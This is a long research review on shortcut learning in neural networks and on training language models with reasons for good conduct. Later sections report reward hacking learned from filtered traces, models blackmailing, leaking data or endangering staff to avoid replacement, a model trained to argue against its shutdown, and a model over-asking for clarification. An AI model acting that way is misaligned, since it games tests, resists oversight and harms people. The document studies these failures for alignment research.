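Here g is the network's score for the correct class, and the sum in the denominator covers the marked words and both random selections. If the marked words score 2 and the random selections 1 and 0, the loss is 0.41. If all three score the same, it is ln 3, or about 1.10.

For each task, an algorithm chose 30 pairs of weights to trace the Pareto frontier, the set of models that can't improve on one objective without getting worse on the other. A model with 83.5% accuracy and 81.5% plausibility is not in this set if another reaches 84% and 82%. For the language models, Resck and colleagues trained only the final layer. This makes the problem convex, so every point on the frontier of the two training losses corresponds to some pair of weights.

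DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, was trained to classify posts as hate speech or normal. With labels alone, it reached 84.8% accuracy and about 81.0% plausibility, a measure of how well attribution scores ranked the marked words above the rest. At w₁ = 0.20 and w₂ = 0.80, or λ = 4, accuracy fell by 0.80 points to 84.0% and plausibility rose by 1.11 points to about 82.1%. The highest plausibility on the trade-off curve was 3.3 points above the level with labels alone, excluding posts whose attributions had already matched the marks perfectly.

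The accuracy lost for each point of plausibility gained varies a lot. On the same task, a simple word-count classifier gained 7.0 points of plausibility but lost 9.4 points of accuracy, at a λ of about 500. In five of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the chosen model was slightly better than the original on both measures. Resck and colleagues picked these models by eye from the test results, which makes gains on both measures more likely. Such gains are also possible without this selection, because the frontier on the training losses doesn't guarantee a trade-off on new texts.

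Neither axis of the curve measures how much a network relies on a particular feature. Accuracy can fall because the network relies less on a shortcut, as in the clothing experiments. A rise in plausibility can mean that the network uses the marked words more, or that it has learned to respond to them when they appear alone. Resck and colleagues leave the effect on shortcuts to future work, and expect that removing shortcuts would require retraining most of the network.

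In the punctuation experiment, such a curve would not show a large difference between two models. When 75% of the training reviews contained the shortcut, BERT scored 1.00 on test reviews with the same punctuation pattern, both with people's marks as attention targets and without attention training. The agreement between SHAP and people's marks was 0.55 with those targets and 0.54 without attention training. The two models would be at almost the same point on a curve drawn from those reviews, but on reviews with the original punctuation one scored 0.83 and the other 0.55.

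## When the reasoning trace itself carries the shortcut

The punctuation in the film reviews was a shortcut in the input. A network that writes a reasoning trace also takes it as input, so the trace can add shortcuts that the question did not contain. A number in an early step may always equal the answer, or the position of the answer in the text may reveal it. If such a pattern holds throughout training, the network can predict every token of the trace correctly and still get the answer from the shortcut instead of the intended reasoning.

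### Copying a value from an earlier step

In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts of this kind. They trained small transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. For add(square(double(2)), 1), the steps in the trace are double(2) = 4, square(4) = 6, and 6 + 1 = 7.

They compared two networks trained on the same computations. One reads the whole trace so far before writing each token. The other, a recursive model, solves each subproblem in a fresh context and passes back only the result, so its context at the final addition contains the 6 and the 1 but not the 4.

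In one construction, the expression squares the value z of a nested part twice, then adds a second number chosen so that the total is z again. If z is 3, squaring twice gives 81, so the last digit is 1, the second number is 2 and the answer is 3. A network can add 1 and 2, or it can copy the 3 from earlier in the trace. In the shifted test, the second number is random. If it is 5, the right answer is 6, but copying still gives 3. The full-trace network answered 7.0% of these questions correctly and gave z as its answer 92.7% of the time.

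In another construction, the task is to decide whether a sum is even. In training, the answer token's position in the trace was even or odd depending on whether the answer was yes or no, and the test reversed this relationship. The full-trace network got 9.7% right, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had learned to answer from the position. The recursive model got 99.7% right because its positions restart with each subproblem.

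The table gives results for all six constructions, with 300 test expressions per cell. The shortcut rate is the share of the full-trace network's answers on the shifted test that match the shortcut.

| What agreed with the answer in training | Full trace, ordinary test | Full trace, shifted test | Shortcut rate | Recursive model, shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A value returned by a nested part | 100.0% | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
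| A number used in a step whose result is then discarded | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| The sum of the first three results in a nested part | 100.0% | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| The sum of the last three results | 100.0% | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
| The sum of the positions at which a result is 0 | 100.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Even or odd position of the answer | 100.0% | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

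Some of these shortcuts are surprising, because adding up three scattered results is no easier for a person than adding the two numbers in the last step. For most of the constructions, though, the network can either combine the intermediate values or use a shortcut, as at the last step of the parity task, and a larger explanation weight does not determine which it does.

The recursive model succeeds partly because Yang and colleagues chose constructions in which its context does not reveal the shortcut. Hiding text helps only if the hidden part contains the shortcut, so they left out variants in which the visible values determined z, which would have let the recursive model learn the same shortcut.

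### Why hiding part of the trace helps

Several rules fit the training data, and the full-trace network fails because it learns a different one from the recursive model, not because it lacks capacity. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer reading the whole trace can imitate the recursive model with a fixed number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters. With enough examples, the full-trace network also caught up with the recursive model on ordinary test data.

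To analyse this choice, they assume a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with its training data. Let x be a complete trace and Π(x) the part the recursive model can read, and suppose the correct next token depends only on Π(x). Let f be a rule that reads all of x, fits the training data, and is shorter than every fitting rule that reads only Π(x). They prove that, for at least one training trace x, f must give different outputs on x and on Π(x) alone.

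To prove this, suppose f gave the same output for x and Π(x) on every training trace. Then applying f to Π(x) would also fit the training data, using only the visible part and a rule of the same length. This contradicts the assumption that all such rules are longer, so the two outputs must differ on at least one training trace. A network that has learned such a shortcut can therefore solve a subproblem inside a familiar trace but get the same subproblem wrong when it appears alone.

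A rule that depends only on Π(x) cannot fail in this way, but the guarantee covers only subproblems that appeared in training. Gradient descent also doesn't search for the shortest rule, so the theorem explains the experiments only to the extent that networks prefer simple rules.

In a further experiment with no planted shortcut, both networks trained on traces of up to 595 tokens. On traces 25% to 50% longer, the full-trace network's accuracy fell to 24.5%, while the recursive model's stayed at 99.3%. On traces more than five times as long, the accuracies were 9.7% and 76.4%. Yang and colleagues link this drop to shortcuts too, but it may have a simpler cause: their networks learn a separate vector for each position in the text, and the full-trace network had no training at the later positions. The results with planted shortcuts are better evidence because the wrong answers there match a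 specific rule.

These networks had about 11 million parameters and learned from scratch on data in which the shortcuts always held. Larger pretrained models can learn to copy too. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems learned to copy a hint in the prompt, and failed when the hint was removed or replaced. However, that shortcut was in the prompt, not in the model's own reasoning.

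### Steps that are sometimes wrong

A network may also ignore its trace because the written steps are less reliable than the question. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* studies this with arithmetic modulo 97. A typical example is 2 × 9 − 19, followed by the written step 18 − 19 and the answer 96.

The researchers corrupted some training examples by replacing a number in the question with a random one, and others by replacing the first number of the written step. The final answer always came from the original numbers. With 1% of questions and 10% of steps corrupted, a network that answers from the step is right about 90% of the time, and one that answers from the question is right about 99% of the time.

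The network learned these rules in turn. At first it answered from the step, with 90% accuracy. Later, when the question and step disagreed, it spread its probability almost evenly over all possible answers. Finally it ignored the step and reached 99% accuracy. A five-layer network went through these stages faster than a three-layer one. So longer training, or a larger network, can make the answer depend less on the trace while ordinary accuracy rises.

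To measure this dependence, the team replaced the number in the network's own written step with a random one and checked whether its answer changed. The answer almost always changed with the step when training contained little noise, but mostly stayed the same once the noise passed a threshold that depended on how noisy the questions were.

Without noise, the network could have answered equally well from the question or the step, and it used the step, probably because the step needs one operation and the question needs two. When the question needed three operations, it took more noise in the steps before networks began to skip them. When the team swapped the question and the step, the network still answered from the simpler expression. A preference for simplicity can therefore lead networks to use the written reasoning, although in the experiments of Yang and colleagues it led them to use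 the shortcut.

The same study tested a shortcut in the question. The questions had the form (a − b) × c or (a + b) × c, now with remainders after division by 38, and the written step gave d × c, where d is the result of the bracket. The researchers treated c = 0, 2 or 19 as shortcuts because these values can reveal the answer without the bracket. They found that replacing d changed the answer less often on these questions than on the full test set. (One sentence in the paper has this the other way round, but the figure caption and the two other measures agree on the direction.)

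For d × 0, the answer would stay unchanged even if the network always followed its written step, because the answer is 0 whatever d is. This result therefore may not mean that the network skips the step when a shortcut is available. The next table shows how often a random replacement would leave the answer unchanged in a network that always follows its step.

| Value of c | Possible answers | Chance that a step-following network keeps its answer |
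|---|---|---|
| 0 | only 0 | 100% |
| 19 | 0 or 19 | 50% |
| 2 | 19 even numbers | 5% |
| Average of these three | | 52% |
| Average of all 38 values | | 8% |

A gap of 44 percentage points would therefore appear even if the shortcut had no effect on how the network reasons. The study also measures the share of correct answers after a wrong written step, which has the same problem. The experiment would need to compare the network with this baseline, or use a cue that reveals the answer without making the step irrelevant. The results on noise don't depend on these special values and are much more convincing.

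Developers can also try to make the answer depend on the trace. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) describe reasoning as faithful when information goes from the question to the answer only through the trace. When they controlled this flow during training, shortcuts became more visible in the written reasoning, and in some settings the models also followed wrong hints less often. Making a shortcut visible is a separate benefit from reducing its use, as with the models that learned to report their use of hints.

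### Gradients concentrated on the answer

If a network can answer without its trace, perhaps training examples that encourage this leave a sign in the gradient. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, look for two such signs. One is a gradient that points in a different direction from the gradient on a validation set without the shortcut. The other is a gradient that comes mostly from the answer tokens:

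R = (sum of gradient lengths over answer tokens) / (sum over answer and reasoning tokens)

They treat a high R as a sign that the network is learning what to answer instead of how to reason. With A for the cosine between the example's gradient and the validation gradient, each example gets a score

S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

and a training weight of exp(−3S). For example, an example with A = 0 and R = 0.8 has a score of 0.6 and a weight of about 0.17. When R is above 0.5, the method also halves the gradient from the answer tokens. For that example, this has the same effect on the balance as doubling the explanation weight λ.

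The tests used a transformer with 3.2 million parameters and three yes-or-no tasks. In one, the network decides whether a + b is at least 10. The shortcut is to check whether a is at least 5, which gives the wrong answer for 7 + 1. The labels followed the shortcut rule in 70% of the 2,000 training examples and the true rule in the rest.

| Method | Accuracy, average of three tasks | Accuracy where the shortcut is wrong |
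|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 19.4% |
| Example weights only | 75.2% | 40.1% |
| Gradient changes only | 73.5% | 40.5% |
| Both | 92.5% | 87.9% |

The improvement is large but hard to attribute to the balance between answer and trace. Throughout training, the method also used a validation set of 500 labelled examples that all followed the true rule and on which the shortcut fails. Cao and colleagues did not test the two signs separately, so R may have contributed little.

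Their search over settings supports this. They reduced the answer gradient of flagged examples by 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, which multiplies λ for those examples by about 1.1, 1.4, 2 and 3.3. Accuracy on examples where the shortcut is wrong was 73.6%, 68.0%, 74.2% and 69.6%, with no trend. Accuracy varied far more with the strength of the example weights, from 44.0% to 74.2%.

R itself may also be unreliable. In the earlier example with 26 explanation tokens, the label's share of the error fell to 0.5% once the network had learned a shortcut. If gradient lengths are roughly proportional to the errors, R is just as low on examples where the shortcut works. On an example where the shortcut fails, the network gives the correct label a probability of about 0.01, and R rises to 33%. With a shorter or more predictable explanation, R would exceed 50%, and the method would reduce the weight of the examples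 that contradict the shortcut. The comparison with the validation gradient can correct this, but only because somebody has already removed the shortcut from the validation set.

The gradient changes have a similar flaw. When A is below 0.3, the method removes the part of the example's gradient that lies along the validation gradient. That part is harmful when A is negative, but when A is 0.2, for example, it would have reduced the validation loss.

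More generally, checking whether the answer gets a high share of the gradient can't detect a shortcut that the network reads from the trace, or a bad habit in the trace tokens themselves. If the trace tokens contain a bad habit, moving loss weight from the answer to the trace would strengthen it.

### Honest answers after reasoning about cheating

Many developers collect traces from a model, keep those that end in a correct answer and train on them. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that this rewards text that helps produce the answer, whether or not the text validly derives it. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout show experimentally that such filtering can also spread bad behaviour that appears in none of the final answers.

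The behaviour is reward hacking, which here means writing code to pass a test instead of solving the problem. Each coding problem came with several test cases, including a wrong one that a program could pass only by treating its input as a special case. The team told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and 28% of its solutions hacked the tests. They sampled ten solutions per problem, kept one without a hack, and removed any hacks they had missed, which left 146 examples.

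They then trained GPT-4o-mini on these solutions in two ways. Ordinary training kept the instruction to pass the tests in the prompt. Re-contextualised training, as they call it, removed the instruction but kept the reasoning the model had written under its influence. Both sets of examples had the same honest code. On new problems of the same kind, ordinary training lowered the rate of cheating, as expected, while re-contextualised training raised it significantly above the untrained model's.

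The increase was nearly as large as the increase from ordinary training on solutions that all cheated. One commenter noted that this comparison is less striking than it sounds, because the ordinary training kept the instruction in the prompt, so the model could learn to cheat when told to without becoming more likely to cheat otherwise. Training on cheating solutions with the instruction removed produced the highest rate.

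The reasoning for half of the honest solutions mentioned the test cases. In 32% it included a stated intention to pass them, and in 20% it identified one as wrong. In one example, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The reasoning included the option of adding a condition to work around the error, but the code returned the correct minimum.

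The team's main explanation is that the model learned this way of reasoning. Without the instruction in the prompt, the trained model thought about the tests more often, and this sometimes led it to cheat. Turner, who supervised the work, thinks this supports the view that training strengthens both a rewarded output and the computations that led to it. A commenter objected that the experiment supports only the weaker claim that training on a line of reasoning makes it more likely, because gradient descent may produce the same words through different internal computations.

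Another possible cause is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text generated by a similar model even though the text shows no sign of it. This happens mainly when both models come from the same original network, so the team trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. GPT-4o also cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less. But every model cheated more after re-contextualised training than after ordinary training, so the effect can't be purely subliminal. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so subliminal learning may still play some part there, and Azarbal later wrote that both causes probably contribute.

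The results for GPT-4.1 fit a suggestion from the comments that the training had two opposing effects, teaching models to think about cheating but also to write honest code. Learning to think about cheating has more effect on a model that rarely considers it. It changes little in a model that already cheats often, where training on honest code has more cheating to reduce.

Another objection is that if the filter removes the problems that are easy to cheat on, reasoning about cheating may be the closest thing to cheating that the remaining problems allow, and training would reward it. The commenter who raised this predicted that keeping one honest solution per problem would at least halve the effect on other models. The team had already done so. Their procedure drops a problem only when all ten attempts cheat, which would happen about a third of the time even for a problem with a 90% cheating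 rate.

The filter could also have missed some hacks. The team searched the examples by hand and removed two or three special cases that the automatic judge had missed. They had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed.

The experiment has no control trained on the same honest programs without any reasoning, which would show how much the reasoning contributes. This control corresponds to setting λ to zero in the joint loss. If the reasoning causes the effect, the increase should disappear at zero and grow with λ. The team agreed that this would be a valuable test. They also consider the mechanism an unlikely cause of reward hacking in today's leading models, since developers don't normally remove such an instruction between generating solutions and training on them.

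Changing the prompt can also have the opposite effect. *Countdown-Code* (2026) added a sentence to the training prompts that invited models to exploit a loophole, then removed it after training. Two Qwen models exploited the loophole almost every time during training, but hardly ever without the sentence. The models learned to cheat only when the sentence was present, because it accounted for the cheating. In the experiment with honest answers, nothing in the training prompt accounted for the reasoning about tests, so the models learned it as their normal approach to a problem.

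## Teaching language models the reasons for good conduct

If a model can pick up reasoning about cheating from honest programs, it may also pick up reasoning about ethics from examples of good conduct. Developers usually teach conduct by fine-tuning a language model on conversations in which the assistant does the right thing. These examples don't determine which value the model learns, just as labels don't determine which feature a network learns. For example, if the assistant in a training conversation refuses to help hide a safety defect, a model could learn to protect people, to obey the law, or to refuse whenever a message mentions a defect. All three models would have the same loss on this conversation and would differ only in situations that the training data leaves out.

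Two projects that the AI company Anthropic published in May 2026 add the reasons for good conduct to the training data. One puts them in documents that the model trains on before it sees any examples, and the other puts them in the example responses.

### One set of cheeses, two values

A model spec is a document that describes how a model should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li and colleagues generated varied documents discussing a spec and the reasons behind it. For the cheese experiment, they trained Llama 3.1-8B on these documents before it had learned to hold conversations.

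The example conversations expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie, which could reflect a preference for affordable things, for American things, or just for particular cheeses. After training on the same conversations, each model generalised to the value given as the reason in its own documents, either affordability or American culture. Similarly, the odd-one-out agents followed the feature named in their explanations.

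The reasons come in an earlier training stage, without a λ, so the examples can later strengthen their effect or undo it.

Models trained on the documents and then on general instructions, without the cheese conversations, generalised less well than models trained on both the documents and the conversations. Li and colleagues take this to mean that documents teach the value and examples teach the model to act on it.

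A simpler explanation is that documents praising affordability make a model favour cheap things, whatever it later learns about cheese. Baines and colleagues separated the two explanations with a measure of interaction:

T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

T is how strongly the model shows the value, measured here by how often it picks the cheaper item. Suppose that rate is 30% with neither kind of training, 40% after the documents alone and 35% after the cheese conversations alone. If the two effects add up, training on both should give 45%. A rate of 60% would mean an interaction of 15 percentage points, which the documents could produce by changing what the model learns from the conversations.

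They repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models. The table gives the interaction for each value, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Affordability | Pro-American views |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 (−0.083 to 0.003) | 0.160 (0.110 to 0.210) |
| Gemma | 0.115 (0.069 to 0.162) | 0.043 (0.004 to 0.081) |
| OLMo | −0.008 (−0.056 to 0.039) | 0.092 (0.049 to 0.136) |
| Qwen | −0.025 (−0.068 to 0.018) | 0.020 (−0.029 to 0.069) |
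| Mistral Nemo | 0.199 (0.139 to 0.260) | 0.010 (−0.032 to 0.052) |
| Granite | 0.084 (0.039 to 0.129) | 0.062 (0.019 to 0.106) |

Five of the twelve effects are indistinguishable from zero, and Gemma's effect for pro-American views is marginal. Each effect comes from a single training run, so the intervals don't account for variation between runs.

The interaction can be positive even when the cheese conversations make a model less pro-American. After the documents about American culture, OLMo gave fewer pro-American answers with the cheese conversations than without them. Its interaction is positive only because the conversations lowered the score even more when there had been no documents. So the documents can affect what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but the effect is unreliable in models of this size.

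### An agent about to be replaced

Li and colleagues also ran tests with higher stakes, in which the model works as a company's email agent and discovers that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential information or endangering an employee.

The spec for this experiment explains how fear of termination can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the ends justify the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The examples were single exchanges with a user, whereas the test involved tools and a long series of emails.

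The table shows how often the models behaved harmfully. Each cell gives the rate Li and colleagues reported, followed by the rate Baines and colleagues measured on the released models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% / 67% | 54% / 51% |
| Examples with reasoning traces | 48% / 48% | 14% / 14% |
| Documents, then examples with traces | 5% / 3% | 7% / 11% |

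The documents account for most of the improvement in Qwen2.5, but in Qwen3 most of it comes from the examples alone, and the documents add only three points in the second set of measurements. On both models, documents followed by examples without traces beat examples with traces, so a model can benefit from the reasons without training on traces.

The advantage on Qwen3 looks fragile in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026). The released model trained on examples alone behaved harmfully 12.3% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the one also trained on the documents. The whole improvement came from scenarios about secretly copying data out, where the rate fell from 20% to zero. In scenarios where the model could cause a person's death, the rate rose from 4.7% to 8.7%. When de la Fuente and Conmy repeated the fine-tuning themselves,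 without documents, the overall rate fell to between 2% and 3%. Rates from different sessions are hard to compare, but for this model, small differences in the fine-tuning seem to matter about as much as the documents do.

Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000, with 41 million tokens of documents. The documents helped Qwen2.5 at every number of examples, and with them it needed about 40 times fewer examples for a comparable result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer without traces and 10 times fewer with them. These figures don't count the training on the documents, and each point comes from one training run. With the most data, Qwen3 came close to zero when trained only on examples with traces, so the test could no longer show any benefit from the documents. Li and colleagues suggest that the benefit may not last when developers do a lot of reasoning training.

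A low rate of harmful behavior could also mean that the model has become less capable. The released Qwen3 model trained on examples alone answered 46% of a set of hard science questions correctly, compared with about 70% before training, and models trained this way often failed to give a final answer. de la Fuente and Conmy attribute this to training on traces written by another model, Claude. When they mixed in Qwen3's own responses to ordinary prompts from the start of training, the model scored 68.7% on the science questions and behaved harmfully in only 4% of the tests. Lost ability therefore can't explain most of the improvement.

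Training examples that contradict the spec can undo the documents' effect. Baines and colleagues replaced some of Qwen2.5's training examples with responses that went against the spec. When they replaced 2%, harmful behaviour rose from 6% to 31% in the model trained on the documents, and reached 65% in the model without them. When they replaced 20%, the documents no longer kept the rate below that of the untrained model. Qwen3 was more resistant and reached its original rate only when 80% of the examples were bad. The documents gave more protection here than the charter for trading ships did.

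### Explained rules and more detailed rules

Explaining a rule also makes the spec longer and more detailed, which might help by itself. Li and colleagues tested this with three specs built on the same five rules. One stated only the rules, and another explained the values behind them. The third divided the rules into many subrules and was as long as the version with explanations. The amounts of documents and examples were also equal.

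Both longer specs reduced harmful behaviour, so much of the benefit might come from added detail, whether subrules or explanations. Explanations had a clearer advantage in reducing policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. For Qwen2.5, the misuse rate was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

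This makes sense because a model can still stretch the wording of a subrule, while an explanation gives the rule's purpose. But misusing a policy is only one way a model can arrive at a harmful action, so the comparison is stronger evidence that explanations keep models from misreading rules than that they can replace detail.

Describing a rule is often not enough to make a model follow it. Baines and colleagues left two of the shipping charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. Training on documents about the whole charter raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Both models followed the other five clauses almost perfectly with or without the documents. The gains on the two omitted clauses shrank when the team replaced worked examples in the documents with descriptions.

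They found an even weaker result with "Python 4", an invented programming language. Fine-tuning on some of its rules made models use the other rules less, although the documents had covered them all. This shows that a model can learn what a document contains without applying it to new tasks. But the documents taught rules rather than moral reasons, so we can't tell from these results how widely a model would apply a value that had been explained to it.

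### Refusals with more reasoning

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, put the reasons in the example responses instead. Anthropic had found that Claude and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. The team traced Claude's behavior mainly to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools.

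Researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios, keeping only those in which the assistant resisted. This training reduced the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%, even though the examples closely resembled the test.

Next they generated responses with added instructions in the prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules, then deleted the instructions before training. The assistant resisted temptation in both the old and new transcripts, but the new responses contained more reasoning about ethics. Misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data.

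The most efficient dataset looked much less like the test. It consists of conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and asks for advice. In one, the person in charge of a power grid's cybersecurity wants to let automatic defences disrupt more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to choose a limit, asks why an earlier automatic response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to make human approval faster.

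| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None of these datasets | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, misconduct filtered out | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Test-like scenarios, more ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The amount of data doesn't explain the gap between the two smaller test-like datasets, because the results were similar when the team cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts.

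In all these datasets, the reasons were part of the answer the user sees. The team had switched off Claude's separate reasoning trace. They don't report a loss weight for the reasons, so the length of the reasons probably determined that weight.

### Better reasons or better responses

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their comparisons support this, but none of them changes only the reasons.

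The filtered responses already contained some reasons. In a published example generated without extra instructions, the assistant refuses to sabotage a competitor because doing so would compromise its integrity. The experiment therefore compares responses that contain some ethical reasoning with responses that contain more. The deleted instructions also changed the responses in other ways, such as encouraging the assistant to report problems and leave decisions to people.

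The advice dataset shows even more clearly how hard it is to separate the effect of reasons from the effect of response quality. As a last step, another copy of Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. When the team skipped this step, misconduct was 19%, barely below the original 22%. So training on conversations about dilemmas isn't enough. But rewriting can improve judgement, tone and practical advice along with the reasons. A useful control would keep the rewritten advice and remove only the ethical reasoning.

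de la Fuente and Conmy tried something close to this on a small Qwen model. They trained it to give more weight to animal welfare in everyday advice, then made a version of the training responses that kept the recommendations but replaced the concern for animals with ordinary practical reasons. Models trained on the original reasons expressed more concern for animals on new questions. However, the judge scored how much concern the response expressed. A model could score well by repeating the kind of reasons it had learned, even if its recommendations hadn't changed.

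They used the same approach to teach a model to argue against its own shutdown. Training on the responses with the most explicit reasons for staying in operation again had the strongest effect in new scenarios. Training on reasons can evidently help a bad trait generalize as well as a good one, as it did with the traces about test cases.

Their simplest experiment has the best controls. They trained Qwen3-4B to put a box around its final answers to math problems, then checked whether it also boxed its answers to other prompts, such as requests for gift ideas. Some versions of the training data added a sentence to each response.

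| Added sentence | Answers boxed outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| The same sentence, with no loss on the boxed answer | 97.4% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems" | 62.5% |
| Other irrelevant sentences | 21.5% to 44.5% |

An irrelevant sentence produced a gain of 52 points, compared with 84 for the relevant one. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, all 84 points would have seemed to come from the reason. Kutasov and colleagues don't report a similar control, so it isn't clear how much of their improvement irrelevant text would also have produced.

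The boxing sentence also states a policy without giving a reason for it. It probably works mainly through the text the model writes. Once the model has written that it always boxes its answers, the obvious way to continue is to box one. Inserting the sentence at test time also made boxes more likely. This account fits the result of training without loss on the boxed answer, which is like putting all the weight on the explanation and none on the demonstrated behaviour.

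Claude's reasons might work in the same way. In a published test response from the model trained on advice, Claude lists its options and rejects blackmail as manipulative before deciding to accept being replaced. Replacing this reasoning during the test, as researchers have done with arithmetic steps, could show whether the decision changes, but Kutasov and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

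Other changes to the training data helped without adding reasons. In reinforcement learning, Claude's behaviour improved faster when the team added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to ordinary chats, although Claude never needed the tools. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) also reports broad improvements from rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Some of the advice dataset's benefit may therefore come from its variety.

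### Tests further from the training data

Training close to the test can also improve the test score without improving conduct elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on those scenarios. These two models differ in many ways, so a fairer comparison is between the experimental versions of Sonnet 4, which Kutasov and colleagues put through a broader automated assessment. The version trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score for misconduct, ahead of versions trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

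Training on documents has had mixed results on tests far from the training material. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a largely negative result in March 2026, before either Anthropic project appeared. The team trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of fiction about AIs, who behaved well in one version and badly in another. The stories gave the AIs' reasons for rejecting the alternative. The team then trained the models on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

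On multiple-choice questions similar to the stories, the models differed as expected. On most tests of realistic conversations, it made little difference whether the AIs in the stories had behaved well or badly. On tasks where the model had to act, average scores were no different from those of a model trained without the stories. This partly fits the cheese experiment, where documents without examples also generalised less well.

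But documents without matching examples worked better for Kutasov and colleagues, who trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, then on general chat data. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Quantity doesn't seem to explain the difference, since one of their sets of just over 300 million tokens cut blackmail from over 60% to 25%. The content may matter more, since their documents described the character the model itself was supposed to have, while OpenAI used stories about fictional AIs.

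The later training also differed. In the Anthropic experiment, the improvement survived reinforcement learning that itself rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas the reasoning training at OpenAI included no such reward. Baines and colleagues found that the later training method also mattered in a Gemma model. Earlier training on the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when measured after fine-tuning on ambiguous shipping decisions, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same decisions without reasoning traces.

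Further training can largely erase a learned value, even when the new data is harmless. De la Fuente and Conmy continued training the two released Qwen3 models on harmless general examples. The model trained only on examples of good conduct lost up to 88% of its improvement, while the one also trained on documents lost at most 39%. These figures come from one run per model, but they suggest that the documents make good conduct more durable even when they improve it little at first.

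Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* is the closest adaptation of this approach to a leading company's model, Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on example conversations improved results on all four alignment tests, and training on documents improved results on most of them. The team spent weeks without getting a benefit from the documents, which often damaged the model's abilities. This damage made some tests hard to interpret, because a model that can no longer use tools can look like one that refuses to misuse them.

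They also found that models can learn an unintended pattern from individually sensible examples. To teach good judgement about when to act, they wrote conversations in which the assistant asked for clarification. Together, these conversations also fitted the rule "always ask", and the model then asked for clarification all the time, even when a user wanted to know what 1 + 1 was.

### Knowing the reasons and acting on them

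A model that can state a value doesn't necessarily act on it. At Google DeepMind, early models trained on documents could list the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues did find that models that knew the constitution better also blackmailed less. But their models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so the models hadn't fully adopted the character they could describe.

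In the shipping experiments, some models that wrote a reasoning trace quoted phrases from the charter, used them to narrow down the options, and then made the profitable choice anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them.

A model can also behave well in a test for reasons other than the intended value. In a forum discussion of the cheese paper, a commenter worried that a model that already has an identity might learn from the documents only which traits its developers want to see. Li and colleagues replied that they normally train on documents before the model has an identity, but that the email-agent tests used models that had already learned to act as assistants. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes an experiment that changed a model's beliefs about its grader. The model had promised not to use a restricted tool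 that it needed for a task. Whether it kept the promise depended strongly on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

Unwanted behaviour can also return in a different context. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) examines a related method that ties risky advice to a made-up word, so that the model doesn't give such advice when the word is absent. When the word was in the prompt, misconduct rose to about the level of models trained without the method, so the training had hidden the behaviour without removing it.

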